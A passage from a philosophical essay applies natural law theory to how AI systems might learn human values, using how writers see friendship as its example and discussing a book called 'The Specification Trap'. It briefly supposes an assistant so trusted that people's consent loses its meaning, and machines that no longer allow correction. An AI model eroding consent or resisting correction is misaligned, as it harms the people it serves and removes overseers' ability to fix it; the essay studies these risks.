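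If the 90 writers all took their view from one popular book about getting ahead, together they count as roughly one witness. If the other ten reached their view independently, they outnumber that witness by nine, and the odds are about 38 to 1 that friendship is good in itself. So the same essays support opposite conclusions depending on who influenced whom. A machine could look for signs of influence, such as shared phrases, but it should also check whether the ten share a source, such as Aristotle. The figure of 60 per cent is also a problem, because nobody could establish it without already knowing which writers were right. Kim and colleagues raised the same objection about the intuitions of experts.

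### Keeping the list open to revision

Nothing can correct these machines unless they still allow correction. *The Specification Trap* centers on this concern, arguing that any statement of values, whether a formula or a list of principles, becomes dangerous once it stops changing in response to what it governs. One of its examples is an assistant trained to get people's consent. If people come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused, it still has their explicit approval, but their consent no longer guarantees what it did before.

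Friendship may be changing in a similar way. Pakaluk observes that people increasingly think of an artificial intelligence as a friend. We can't tell whether they are right just from seeing the word "friendship" on a list. A traditional Thomist would ask whether such an attachment completes a social and rational being. A new natural law theorist would ask what people see in the attachment. If they mostly say that the AI is always available and never complains, they are praising its usefulness, and that doesn't support the idea that they have found the good the ten writers described.

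*The Specification Trap* also argues that no formula can capture human values, because values such as liberty, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. Finnis and Grisez agree that the basic goods have no common measure, but they still list them. A list needs no weights, so the objection applies to giving each outcome a single score, not to saying that friendship and knowledge are both good. The difficulty returns when a machine has to choose between those goods. *The Specification Trap* holds that the machine must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or leave the question to a human being. Grisez would allow a fourth possibility, that the person concerned reasonably commits herself to one of the goods without ranking them. A machine acting for her would then have to find out which good she has committed herself to.

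*The Specification Trap* says that designers who simply assume a moral framework move the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. That is true, but both schools think some practical principles need no proof, and the gap may do no harm if the designer relies on one of these. The designer then has to show that the principle needs no proof, with the kind of indirect defense that natural lawyers offer for their own principles.

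Constant revision has its own danger. Suppose the share of writers who call friendship merely useful rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a generation, partly because they have been taking advice from machines. A machine that kept learning from these writers would also come to treat friendship as merely useful. Resisting the change would require a reason to think the earlier writers had understood friendship better, and the percentages can't provide one.
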